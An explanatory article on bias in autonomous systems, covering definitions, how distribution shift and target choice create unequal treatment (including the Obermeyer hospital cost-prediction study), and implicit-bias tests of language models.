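# Bias in autonomous systems when conditions change: where it comes from and how it is detected

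## What bias means in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information and decides or acts without a person approving each decision. Examples include self-driving cars, some software that screens job applications, some hospital programs that estimate a patient's risk, and language-model agents, which use a model trained on text to carry out tasks on a computer. Bias in such a system is a systematic deviation from a statistical, moral or legal standard.

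Concern about bias in automated systems predates the current wave of AI. Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026), traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early computer system for Bank of America in the 1950s and argued that such systems let large institutions reinforce existing hierarchies. The issue reached a wide public in 2016, when ProPublica reported racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. It is still easy to overlook that a system can pass a fairness test and later treat people unequally, without any change to its code, because the people it serves or the conditions around it have changed.

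### Deviation from a standard

In everyday English, "bias" is an accusation, and Birhane's definition of algorithmic bias keeps that sense by covering unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal results that follow attributes such as race or gender. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) use an older, more neutral meaning, in which the word "simply refers to deviation from a standard". Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add that the deviation must be systematic. A screening program that rejects good candidates whenever their CVs show a career break is therefore biased, while a single rejection of a good candidate for no clear reason is a mistake.

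Under the neutral definition, anyone who calls a system biased must name the standard they are using, and a system can be biased by one standard but not another. Danks and London use two professions in the United States as an example. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population, so both professions show a statistical bias. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on what distribution of jobs would be fair and how the imbalance arose.

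In their healthcare example, a developer is training a program to help allocate care, using past records from a time when some people were unjustly denied it. A program that learns faithfully from those records will tend to repeat the pattern, and its decisions will also shape the health of the future population, so the injustice carries forward. The developer might therefore skew the training data on purpose to show the distribution that ought to hold instead of the actual one. The resulting program is biased relative to the actual population but not relative to the moral standard. If the developer leaves the data alone, the reverse is true. No choice of data satisfies both standards while the world and the ideal differ. The case is hypothetical, and it assumes that somebody knows what the just distribution is, which is often hard to determine in practice.

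The conflict remains even when measurement improves. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) separates statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, which accurate data can record. Arrest records are a poor measure of crime if the police target some groups more than others. A perfect measure of crime would remove the statistical bias, but the data would still be biased in the normative sense, because crime rates reflect how a society is arranged, including what it defines as a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar point about loans. The average Black American has less wealth and income than the average white American, so a lender's program may score Black applicants lower on average even if it has no information about race. If past discrimination produced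 the difference in wealth, a bank that acts on the scores may compound the injustice. One view in that entry treats this as a moral reason against relying on the scores, though other reasons can outweigh it.

Some attributes help predict an outcome even though the law forbids their use, so a program has to deviate from either the legal standard or the statistical one. Two people who examine the same system can also apply different standards without noticing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A tool's supplier may have tested it with a statistical measure of fairness, while the person who oversees it at the employer has to consider non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.

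Not everyone accepts the neutral definition. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, object that people who call something "biased" usually don't say what it is biased relative to. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson of 189 papers on AI bias, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term. They consider it insufficient to define bias as deviation from a standard, because that definition doesn't specify who chose the standard or why. Birhane reports a different objection, that such an abstract word makes racism or misogyny sound palatable and makes the harm look like an accident. Researchers also use the term in different ways. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, ran a computer analysis of the abstracts of 6,520 articles and found both a technical conception, concerned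 with how well an algorithm performs, and a sociotechnical one, concerned with its social and ethical consequences. Some of the articles treated bias as a statistical setting to tune.

The objection about hidden standards is strongest for language models that write essays or stories, where there is no decision to check and no agreed right answer. Murray-Rust and colleagues grant that for systems that make decisions about people, a law, a benchmark or a protected attribute can provide an outside standard. The neutral definition seems worth keeping for those systems, as long as the standard is always stated.

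### Autonomy as a matter of degree

The AI Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a low threshold for autonomy. A program that needs a person to type in every input still has some independence, as long as no person controls or specifies the output. The most autonomous systems run with no human involvement. For the study of bias, the most important distinction is narrower, namely whether a person approves each decision before it takes effect.

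The guidelines also distinguish autonomy from adaptiveness, the capacity to learn and change behaviour while in use. An autonomous system need not be adaptive. Its developers can freeze it at release, and it will keep making decisions by the same rules for years.

Job screening shows how automation can remove the human check. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual steps in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). An applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. If an application scores below a set threshold, the system may reject it before any recruiter has read it.

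Employers do not always realise that they have handed a hiring decision to an automated tool. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Its *Key findings* add that some may have wrongly classed their tools as only supporting a human decision, and that many had not fully assessed whether the outcomes were biased. The employers had volunteered, so they may not be typical. Employers are under pressure to automate because reading every application takes so much work. One company in the findings receives around 10,000 a year for 100 roles.

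The same product can be autonomous in one session and supervised in the next. New users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, let it act without asking them to approve individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on an Anthropic study.

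Danks and London worry about autonomous systems because there may be nobody to detect a bias and compensate for it, so harm can go unnoticed until it is too late to correct. This kind of bias is a pattern across many decisions, so it is rarely visible in a single rejection. A recruiter who reads a few hundred rejected CVs might notice that unusually many come from women over fifty. Without that recruiter, the pattern is recorded only in the system's logs, and each applicant knows only her own result. The employer is also unlikely to notice, because it discovers a bad hire within months but never sees the good candidates the software turned away.

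Some evidence suggests that a human check helps. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates in real recruiting and scored them for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The software's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose among those recommendations, the score was 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand. The fairest sets of candidates came from combining recommendations with manual search. These recruiters chose candidates themselves, and someone who approves a list without reading it would not provide the same protection.

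### Reading bias from a table of counts

Measuring bias requires four terms. A group is a set of people who share an attribute such as sex or age, and it is a protected group if unequal treatment based on that attribute is suspect under the law or common morality. The outcome is the fact that the system is meant to predict, which nobody knows for certain when the decision is made. The prediction is the system's estimate of that outcome, often a score between 0 and 1. The decision is based on the prediction, and usually the system selects everyone who scores above a threshold.

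For example, a job-screening system might assess 1,000 applicants from one group. The outcome is whether an applicant is qualified, and 300 of the applicants are.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Not selected | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come straight out of the table. They follow the definitions in Mitchell and colleagues.

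- The base rate is the share of the group for whom the outcome is true: 300 of 1,000, or 30%. It describes the applicants and would be the same if the system did not exist.
- The selection rate is the share of the group that the system selects: 310 of 1,000, or 31%.
- The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the system selects: 240 of 300, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects: 70 of 700, or 10%.
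- The predictive value is the share of selected applicants who are in fact qualified: 240 of 310, or about 77%.

People often confuse the denominators. The same 70 people are 10% of the unqualified applicants and about 23% of the selected ones, and only the first figure is the false positive rate. Even the Stanford entry words its definition incorrectly, dividing by everyone the system flags.

Different rates matter to different people. A qualified applicant wants to know her chance of being selected, which is 80%. The employer knows only whom the system selected, so the useful figure for the employer is the 77% of selected applicants who are qualified. The rates also constrain one another. Selected applicants are either qualified or unqualified, so the selection rate equals the base rate times the true positive rate, plus the share of unqualified applicants times the false positive rate: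 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

Detecting a bias between groups requires a second table, for the second group, to compare with the first. The difference between the two groups on a chosen measure is called the fairness gap, and a gap of zero means parity. If the system selects only 210 of 300 qualified applicants in the second group, the true positive rate there is 70%, and the fairness gap on that measure is 10 percentage points. People disagree about which measure to choose, partly because several attractive criteria of fairness generally cannot all be met at once.

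Measuring bias with the table also depends on how its columns are defined. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that judging a decision biased presupposes knowing the unbiased outcome. If "qualified" really means "a past manager gave people like this good ratings", the table measures the system's agreement with that manager.

### When conditions change

The rates in the table describe how one program performed on 1,000 particular applicants in one place during one period. The same program may produce different rates for other people. This is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it receives in use. The "distribution" is how often each combination of inputs, groups and outcomes occurs. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) notes that common approaches evaluate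 fairness against one fixed distribution, while organisations use models in other regions, at other times and in other institutions.

Moving a system to a new place can make it biased. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that a company means to sell across the United States but trains almost entirely in Pittsburgh. The car may learn local driving customs as if they were general rules. It would then be statistically biased relative to American traffic, even if it had no such bias relative to Pittsburgh's. A car trained for American roads would fail more obviously in Britain, where people drive on the left. In their less obvious example, a healthcare program is moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic. If its decisions are based on the hospital's resources rather than the clinic's, the statistical mismatch leads to bad decisions about who gets care.

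The population a system is used on can change even when the location does not. Mitchell and colleagues stress that people reach a system through some filter. For example, police officers decide whom to arrest, and lenders decide whom to approach with offers. A lender that starts advertising to recent immigrants will receive applications from people whose credit histories differ from those in its old files. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of software that predicts which students will succeed. The same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because the students differ and the universities may use it for different purposes.

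Conditions can change simply because time passes. A hospital may keep the same program for years while its patients age, new treatments arrive and doctors change what they write in the records. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that, under one common kind of shift, some fairness criteria still hold exactly while others can fail, even if the program stays the same.

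A shift can create a bias when it affects some groups more than others. If errors increase equally for everyone, the system gets worse but the fairness gap stays the same. Suppose the screening program selects 80% of qualified applicants in each of two groups, and then the colleges that most of the second group attend rename their certificates. The program, which has not changed, does not match the new names. Its true positive rate for the second group drops to 65%, and the gap grows from zero to 15 percentage points.

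## How bias enters through data, design and use

A fair screening program can become unfair as soon as certificates are renamed, but many systems are already biased when they go into use. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London describe five ways bias can enter a system. Three arise when the system is made, from the data it learns from, the inputs it uses and the way it processes them. The other two arise in use, when somebody uses the system in a setting its makers did not plan for or misreads its output. Danks and London do not claim that the list is complete, and it does not separately cover the choice of what the system should predict.

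### Data, inputs and arithmetic

Most of these systems learn by searching records of past cases for patterns that predict an outcome, so flaws in the records become flaws in the decisions. Sometimes the records leave people out. Fazelpour and Danks describe a developer who builds a face dataset by downloading pictures of celebrities. A face-recognition model trained on that dataset will probably do worse on groups that include few celebrities. A university has no record of how the applicants it rejected would have done, so a model of student success learns only from applicants whom earlier admissions officers accepted.

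In other cases the records include everybody, but some people's entries are wrong. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, label bias. Medical records, for example, omit illness in people who received poor care or had trouble reaching a doctor. More data would help with the celebrity faces, but more medical records of the same kind would have the same omissions.

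Danks and London call the choice of inputs "focus." Legal or moral standards for this choice can conflict with statistical ones, as they have over the use of race in American medicine. Several formulas for estimating a patient's risk included race, and a movement among doctors has pressed to remove it because they believe race-based medicine perpetuates disparities. In 2021 Delgado and colleagues recommended dropping race as a predictor of kidney disease. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that Manski and others have questioned the arguments for removal, and that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce such disparities.

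Deleting an attribute from the data also rarely removes the information it carried. In *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), UNIDIR, the United Nations research institute for disarmament, applied the five routes to weapons and civilian software. UNIDIR describes two hypothetical schoolteachers with the same salary, years in the job, credit score and loan request. A lending program with no data on race can still produce very different decisions for them because it uses their addresses, which are often correlated with race. Danks and London consider a harder case, in which gender might be correlated with a trait that matters for a job and that nobody objects to using, but that employers cannot easily measure. They do not settle whether a program may use gender in its place.

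Even when the data are good and the inputs are permitted, the calculation method can introduce bias. Developers often choose a statistically biased method on purpose because it gives steadier results when data are scarce. Suppose a hiring program estimates how likely graduates of each college are to succeed in a job. The employer has hired only five people from one college, so a single failure moves the raw success rate by 20 percentage points. A common remedy, smoothing, pulls every estimate toward the overall average. The program might add to each college 20 imaginary past hires who succeeded at the average rate of 60%. One failure then moves the estimate by only 4 points.

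Smoothing makes estimates steadier but distorts them more for small groups, so two equally good groups can get different scores. If graduates of the small college really succeed 85% of the time, their smoothed estimate will average (5 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.60) / 25, or 65%. For a college with 500 past hires and the same true rate, it will average (500 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.60) / 520, or 84%. Danks and London think that developers choose most processing bias deliberately, to reduce some other problem, and that it is often worth having. That may be true of smoothing overall, but someone still has to check how it affects each group.

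### Transfer and misreading

Transfer bias arises when people use a system outside the setting it was made for, as when a rural clinic uses the hospital program. It can arise even when the data and the method are sound.

Even when a system has not been moved to a new setting, the person or software module that receives its output can mistake it for a different kind of information. Danks and London describe a monitoring system in which one module gives each person a "surveillance value" and another uses that number to decide whom to track. The number might represent uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that he is doing something suspicious, or his resemblance to known offenders. If it represents uncertainty and the tracking module treats it as suspicion, the system will follow people because it cannot identify them. It would then track people more often if they belong to a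 group whose faces it recognises poorly.

Commanders can make the same kind of mistake with a weapon. UNIDIR describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that fires on ships that cross a certain line. Its commander wrongly believes that it can tell enemy ships from friendly ones, but it only detects which side of the line a ship is on. It fires on friendly ships that cross the line and ignores hostile ships that stay beyond it. The weapon seems biased to the commander, although it is working as its designers intended.

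### One failure with two diagnoses

The type of bias can depend on where a system is meant to be used. Danks and London classify an American self-driving car's failure on British roads as transfer bias because the car was not meant for Britain. If the company had meant the same car, trained on the same data, for roads worldwide, the same failure would arguably be training-data bias, because the data covered too little of the intended area.

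The diagnosis affects who is to blame and how to fix the problem. If the company promised a car for the whole world, its developers should have collected British data, and the fix is to do so and retrain. If it promised a car for America, the fault seems to lie with whoever took it to Britain, and the simplest fix is to use it only in America. The law may divide responsibility differently. Once something has gone wrong, the company also has an interest in describing the intended area narrowly, and Danks and London note that developers often leave the intended use unstated. The distinction is therefore useful only if someone writes down the intended area before release.

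The distinction between training-data bias and transfer bias is also easier to apply to changes of place than to changes over time. Suppose a company makes a self-driving car for use only in Pittsburgh and trains it on good Pittsburgh data. Some years later, a new kind of mobility scooter becomes popular with disabled residents, and the car is slow to recognise it. The car is still used only in Pittsburgh, so whether its errors count as training-data bias or transfer bias depends on whether the makers intended it for Pittsburgh as it was in the training year or for Pittsburgh as long as the car runs.

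An older scheme handles the scooters more easily. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, sorted biases by their origin:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who design a system. A program that advises on loans might mark down applicants who live in poor neighbourhoods.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from the way designers turn human affairs into something a computer can handle. An airline booking screen has room for only so many flights, and travel agents are less likely to book the ones on later screens.
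- Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the designers have finished, because the users, their values or the state of knowledge no longer match the design. One of their examples is a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read.

The scooter problem is emergent bias, whatever the makers intended. Transfer and misreading are also roughly emergent, while processing bias is technical. Training data can fall into more than one category. Records of an unjust world carry pre-existing bias, but a developer might collect data only in Pittsburgh without being prejudiced against anyone. Friedman and Nissenbaum also reserve the word "bias" for discrimination that is both systematic and unfair, so they would not count a harmless statistical bias.

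Their categories make it easier to notice that time matters, but the five routes are more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix. "Emergent" bias covers a car that needs new data, a car that should not be driven in the new conditions, and a driver who has misunderstood the controls.

### Choosing what to predict

Before data collection begins, someone has to choose the target variable, which is the recorded quantity the system will predict. Fazelpour and Danks give this decision its own stage in a later version of the scheme. A university that wants to predict "student success" has to choose a recorded measure of that vague aim, perhaps grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades. An admissions office that relies on the first model would reject more of them.

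Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, named the seller as Optum in *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

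The researchers used scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to compare patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Yet the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

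The software was therefore badly biased as a measure of patients' need, although it was close to unbiased as a predictor of their cost. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder for patients to see a doctor, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

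To estimate the effect on access to care, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase probably overstates what better software could achieve, because the simulation used each patient's actual health in the year that the software had to predict. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their target, which allow a more realistic comparison. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

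| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but the group's share of total spending fell by about a quarter.

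The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When they published, Obermeyer and colleagues were working with the maker, unpaid, on a better target for a future version. Predicting cost was not unusual, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted it.

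Later work has looked for ways to detect a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on 1,024 records from a health-cost dataset, 3% of those available, and reports that this sample was enough to find the least biased of the same three targets. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs in the same case. Inputs matter because some predict the recorded target without predicting the real one. Distance from the nearest clinic, for instance, may predict low spending but not good health. Adding it would improve the cost forecast and push sick people in remote places further down the list. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) uses the original study to caution actuaries that predicting a recorded target accurately does not show that it is the right target.

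The number of chronic illnesses, used as the target, may still understate the needs of Black patients, though by less than cost does. An illness is counted only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and doctors underdiagnose people who have trouble getting care.

Hospitals took a forecast of cost for a measure of need. UNIDIR partly attributes the bias of software that predicts reoffending to a similar misreading: the software forecast arrests, while its users thought it forecast crimes. In the hospital case, telling hospitals what the score means does not change the order of the patients on the list, but changing what the software predicts does.

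### Offsetting one bias with another

When developers cannot remove a bias, they may be able to cancel it. Danks and London consider a field in which the measurements are skewed and nobody can correct them. If developers know how the measurements are skewed, they can skew the processing the other way, so that the system as a whole is unbiased even though each part is biased. UNIDIR gives the example of college admissions. Applicants from low-income homes may score below their ability in an exam because they had less tutoring and fewer learning resources, so a college could add bonus points to their scores.

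The argument works if the skew is stable and well measured. If a scale always shows two kilos too much, subtracting two kilos corrects the reading. An exam's skew is less dependable. Let *d* be the number of points by which the exam understates these applicants' ability, and let *b* be the bonus. The remaining error is *b* − *d*. If both are 10, the error is zero. Now suppose the college's software stays the same, but the government pays for tutoring and *d* falls to 3. The same bonus now overstates the applicants' ability by 7 points, whereas the exam alone would have understated it by only 3. An offset that once matched the bias exactly becomes worse than no offset when the bias shrinks to less than half its former size. If *d* instead rises to 18, the bonus still helps, but 8 points of bias remain.

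Moving the system to another place can have the same effect as the passage of time. UNIDIR doubts that developers of autonomous weapons could get the offset right even the first time. They usually work far from the battlefield, and a difference as slight as soil composition can degrade a weapon's perception. Developers rarely know the full extent of such mismatches, so they typically cannot compensate for them precisely.

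Bias can be hard to correct even with good data. A hospital might try to correct its cost forecasts by adding a fixed sum for each Black patient. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the shortfall in spending at $1,801 a year when they controlled for the number of chronic illnesses, but $1,144 when they controlled for which illnesses patients had. Both figures come from one hospital over a few years, and a hospital whose Black patients could see a doctor more easily would presumably need a smaller sum. The correction would also require the software to use race, which its makers had excluded, and this could count as bias in the legal sense even if it removed the statistical bias.

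An offset that is right on average can still be wrong for most individuals. A Black patient with excellent access to care would receive the full $1,801 offset without needing it, and one with very poor access would still rank too low. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a related problem, in which a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another. The two biases can cancel out in the selection rates, so the groups look equal even though the model applies different rules to their members.

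Whoever maintains an offset must therefore estimate the original bias again whenever the people, the place or the measurement changes. This requires knowing the applicants' true ability or the patients' true need. Developers resort to an offset because their ordinary data do not contain that information.

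## How machine bias differs from human bias

Many of the biases described so far began with people, because the programs learned from people's past decisions and records. Philosophers disagree about whether a program that repeats people's prejudices is biased in the same sense as a prejudiced person. The answer affects whom to blame, and whether the remedies for one kind of bias would work on the other.

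In *Varieties of Bias*, Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) imagines a woman, Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T, who has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking, rejects her. Ms. O believes in equality, but Mary seems less suitable to her for reasons that would not stand up to questioning. At the third university, software trained on the careers of past students rejects Mary. Johnson thinks all three share a bias, because each moves from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

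### The same pattern in people and programs

An earlier paper, Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020), explains how software can reach such a conclusion without anyone having written a sexist rule. One of its examples is a simple program that predicts whether a person is good with computers. The developer supplies examples of people, each with an age and a label, "good" or "bad". To classify a new person, the program finds the five people closest in age and applies the label that most of them have. If most of the older people in the examples are labelled "bad", the program will label a 70-year-old "bad" too. The program acts as if it had been given a stereotype, although its code mentions none and only measures differences in age. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

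Human bias might work in the same way. Johnson describes a colleague who steps in to help elderly Jan join a video call, although the colleague says she believes old people are as good with computers as anyone. She may unconsciously believe otherwise, or she may have no such belief and be comparing Jan with similar people she has met, much as the program does. Johnson offers the second explanation as plausible, not as one psychologists have confirmed. The evidence she cites shows that people and programs produce similar results, not that they do so by the same mechanism. In 2017, for example, Caliskan and colleagues found that software trained on 840 billion words from the internet linked women's names with family words and African-American names with unpleasant words, as people tend to do in tests of implicit bias.

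People also rely on proxies, as a lending program can rely on addresses. A philosophy department might hide applicants' names and compare their publication records. Women hold about 25% of philosophy posts but write only 14–16% of the papers in the field's journals, so this apparently neutral measure would disadvantage them. Ignoring publications, however, might make the department worse at identifying good candidates, at least by traditional standards of academic success. Johnson concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution, because the pattern exists in society before any program or committee picks it up.

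Johnson's general theory is that bias is unavoidable wherever people or machines draw conclusions about new cases. The evidence always fits more than one conclusion, so they need assumptions that favour some conclusions over others. Human vision, for instance, assumes that light comes from above and uses shading to tell bumps from hollows. Johnson counts this assumption as a bias even though it is useful. In the deep sea, where light often comes from below, the same assumption would make bumps look like hollows. The theory therefore suits systems whose surroundings change.

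### Norms, motives and blame

Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, argues that objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Danks and London's definition is similar but allows any standard, whereas Kelly requires a norm with real authority over what people should do or think. He also recognises an innocuous sense of "bias" that applies to things like loaded coins. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this second sense.

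Some systematic errors do not seem to be biases. A critical review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who misapplies one rule in the same way against both teams. His error is systematic, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased, because he favours neither team. Kelly thinks that many biases violate a norm of treating like cases alike, and comparisons between groups are meant to detect such violations.

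Kelly also rejects Johnson's idea that bias exists to settle questions that the evidence leaves open, arguing in his reply to her, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), that many typical cases are not best understood that way. For example, a father who insists that his tone-deaf son is the best singer in the school has all the evidence he needs and ignores it. Johnson had already acknowledged a similar difficulty with confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. She suggested that such habits probably evolved from abilities that do deal with incomplete evidence.

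Kelly's account seems more useful for judging a deployed system, because a critic who uses it must name a norm. But it is unclear which norms apply to software. Unlike a judge, who has a duty to be impartial, a program has no duties, even if its owner does. In the 2024 article, Johnson leaves listing the norms for artificial systems to future research.

A related objection is that machines lack the attitudes that make prejudice blameworthy. Unlike Mr. T, who has a low opinion of women, the admissions software has no opinions about people. Johnson accepts that theories of blame may give good reasons to distinguish human from machine bias. She adds that the comparison could also fail if human bias is essentially emotional.

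Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, avoids much of this objection by separating where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. For the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The bias was in the sorting rule, which had no attitudes. Whether the officials were negligent depends on whether they should have foreseen the delay and its effect, which Stinson considers a grey area. A program can therefore be biased without being to blame, and its bias does not excuse the people who chose the program.

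*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which people judged cases of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they were less likely to see a prejudiced motive behind the decision. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible. An employer that automates a biased process could therefore escape some criticism without treating applicants any more fairly.

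### Language models and tests for implicit bias

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people will state if asked, from implicit bias, which shows up in automatic associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues looked for the same split in AI systems in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), later revised and published in PNAS as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, did very well on existing tests of explicit bias. When a question did not contain enough information to answer, it correctly chose the not-enough-information option 98% of the time instead of falling back on a stereotype.

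The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort pairs of words. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each. The score is the share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the second group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In one typical answer, GPT-4 labeled seven school subjects "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and another seven "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another test, the model labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black", for a score of 1.

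Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 prompts on eight models and found implicit bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes covering race, gender, religion and health. Larger models tended to show more of it.

They also tested the models for bias in decisions. For example, a model might write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate as the executive. The models refused about 20% of these tasks. In the rest, they disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than chance, again on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the bias was weaker than in the word test. The format probably matters a great deal, because GPT-4 had shown very little bias on 70 yes-or-no decisions, whereas these tasks made it divide two roles between two people. Hiring software that ranks applicants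 also compares them with one another, so a test that scores applicants one at a time could miss this bias.

These models are now old, but some later ones show the same pattern. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials of the word test on medical topics. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. Safety training may be part of the cause. According to *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), alignment, the training meant to make models follow human values, increases implicit bias by making models less aware of race.

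The results show that models and people produce similar patterns, but they do not show that similar processes cause them. The human test measures reaction times, while the model test counts word pairings. Bai and colleagues say they do not mean to treat the models as human, and Birhane warns in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that applying such tests to algorithms uncritically can be misleading. The decision results are therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the word scores are.

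Some machine biases also go beyond those found in people. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between comparable items, one pitched by a person and the other by a language model. They chose the item with the machine-written pitch more often than human judges did. A check based only on known human prejudices would not have tested for this preference.

### Consistency, adaptation and repair

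Two recruiters may have opposite prejudices, and one recruiter may judge the same CV differently on different days. Conventional software gives identical applications identical scores. That protects applicants from a recruiter's bad mood, but it also means that a flaw in the scoring affects everyone in the same way. A flaw in software like the hospitals' cost predictor can affect patients across the country, whereas a prejudiced doctor harms only her own patients. Language models are less consistent than conventional software. Scores in the medical study varied so widely around the average that some answers must have run against the stereotype, and a few trials could easily have given the wrong impression.

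People can adapt to changed conditions faster than frozen software can. A recruiter who hears that colleges have renamed their certificates can accept the new names the same afternoon, but the software will keep missing them until somebody updates it. People do not always adapt, though, because a prejudice can survive the loss of the belief behind it. Johnson's 2024 article gives the example of a person who assumes that men are dangerous. Argument may change his belief, yet he may still tend to see an unclear object in a man's hand as a weapon. She suggests that breaking this habit would take repeated exposure to counterexamples.

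Software that adapts quickly is not necessarily safer. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and shut it down 16 hours later because it was posting Nazi propaganda. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models can even develop new social biases as they explore their options.

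The best argument for preferring machines is that they are easier to examine. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, point out that an algorithm's inputs and goals have to be specified far more precisely than a human decision-maker's. An investigator can also submit the same application to an algorithm thousands of times with only the name changed, which is impossible with a person. A person asked to explain a decision may sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with it. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a program used to screen applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. Its developer had modelled it on the choices of the school's own staff, so others could check the staff's habits by examining the program.

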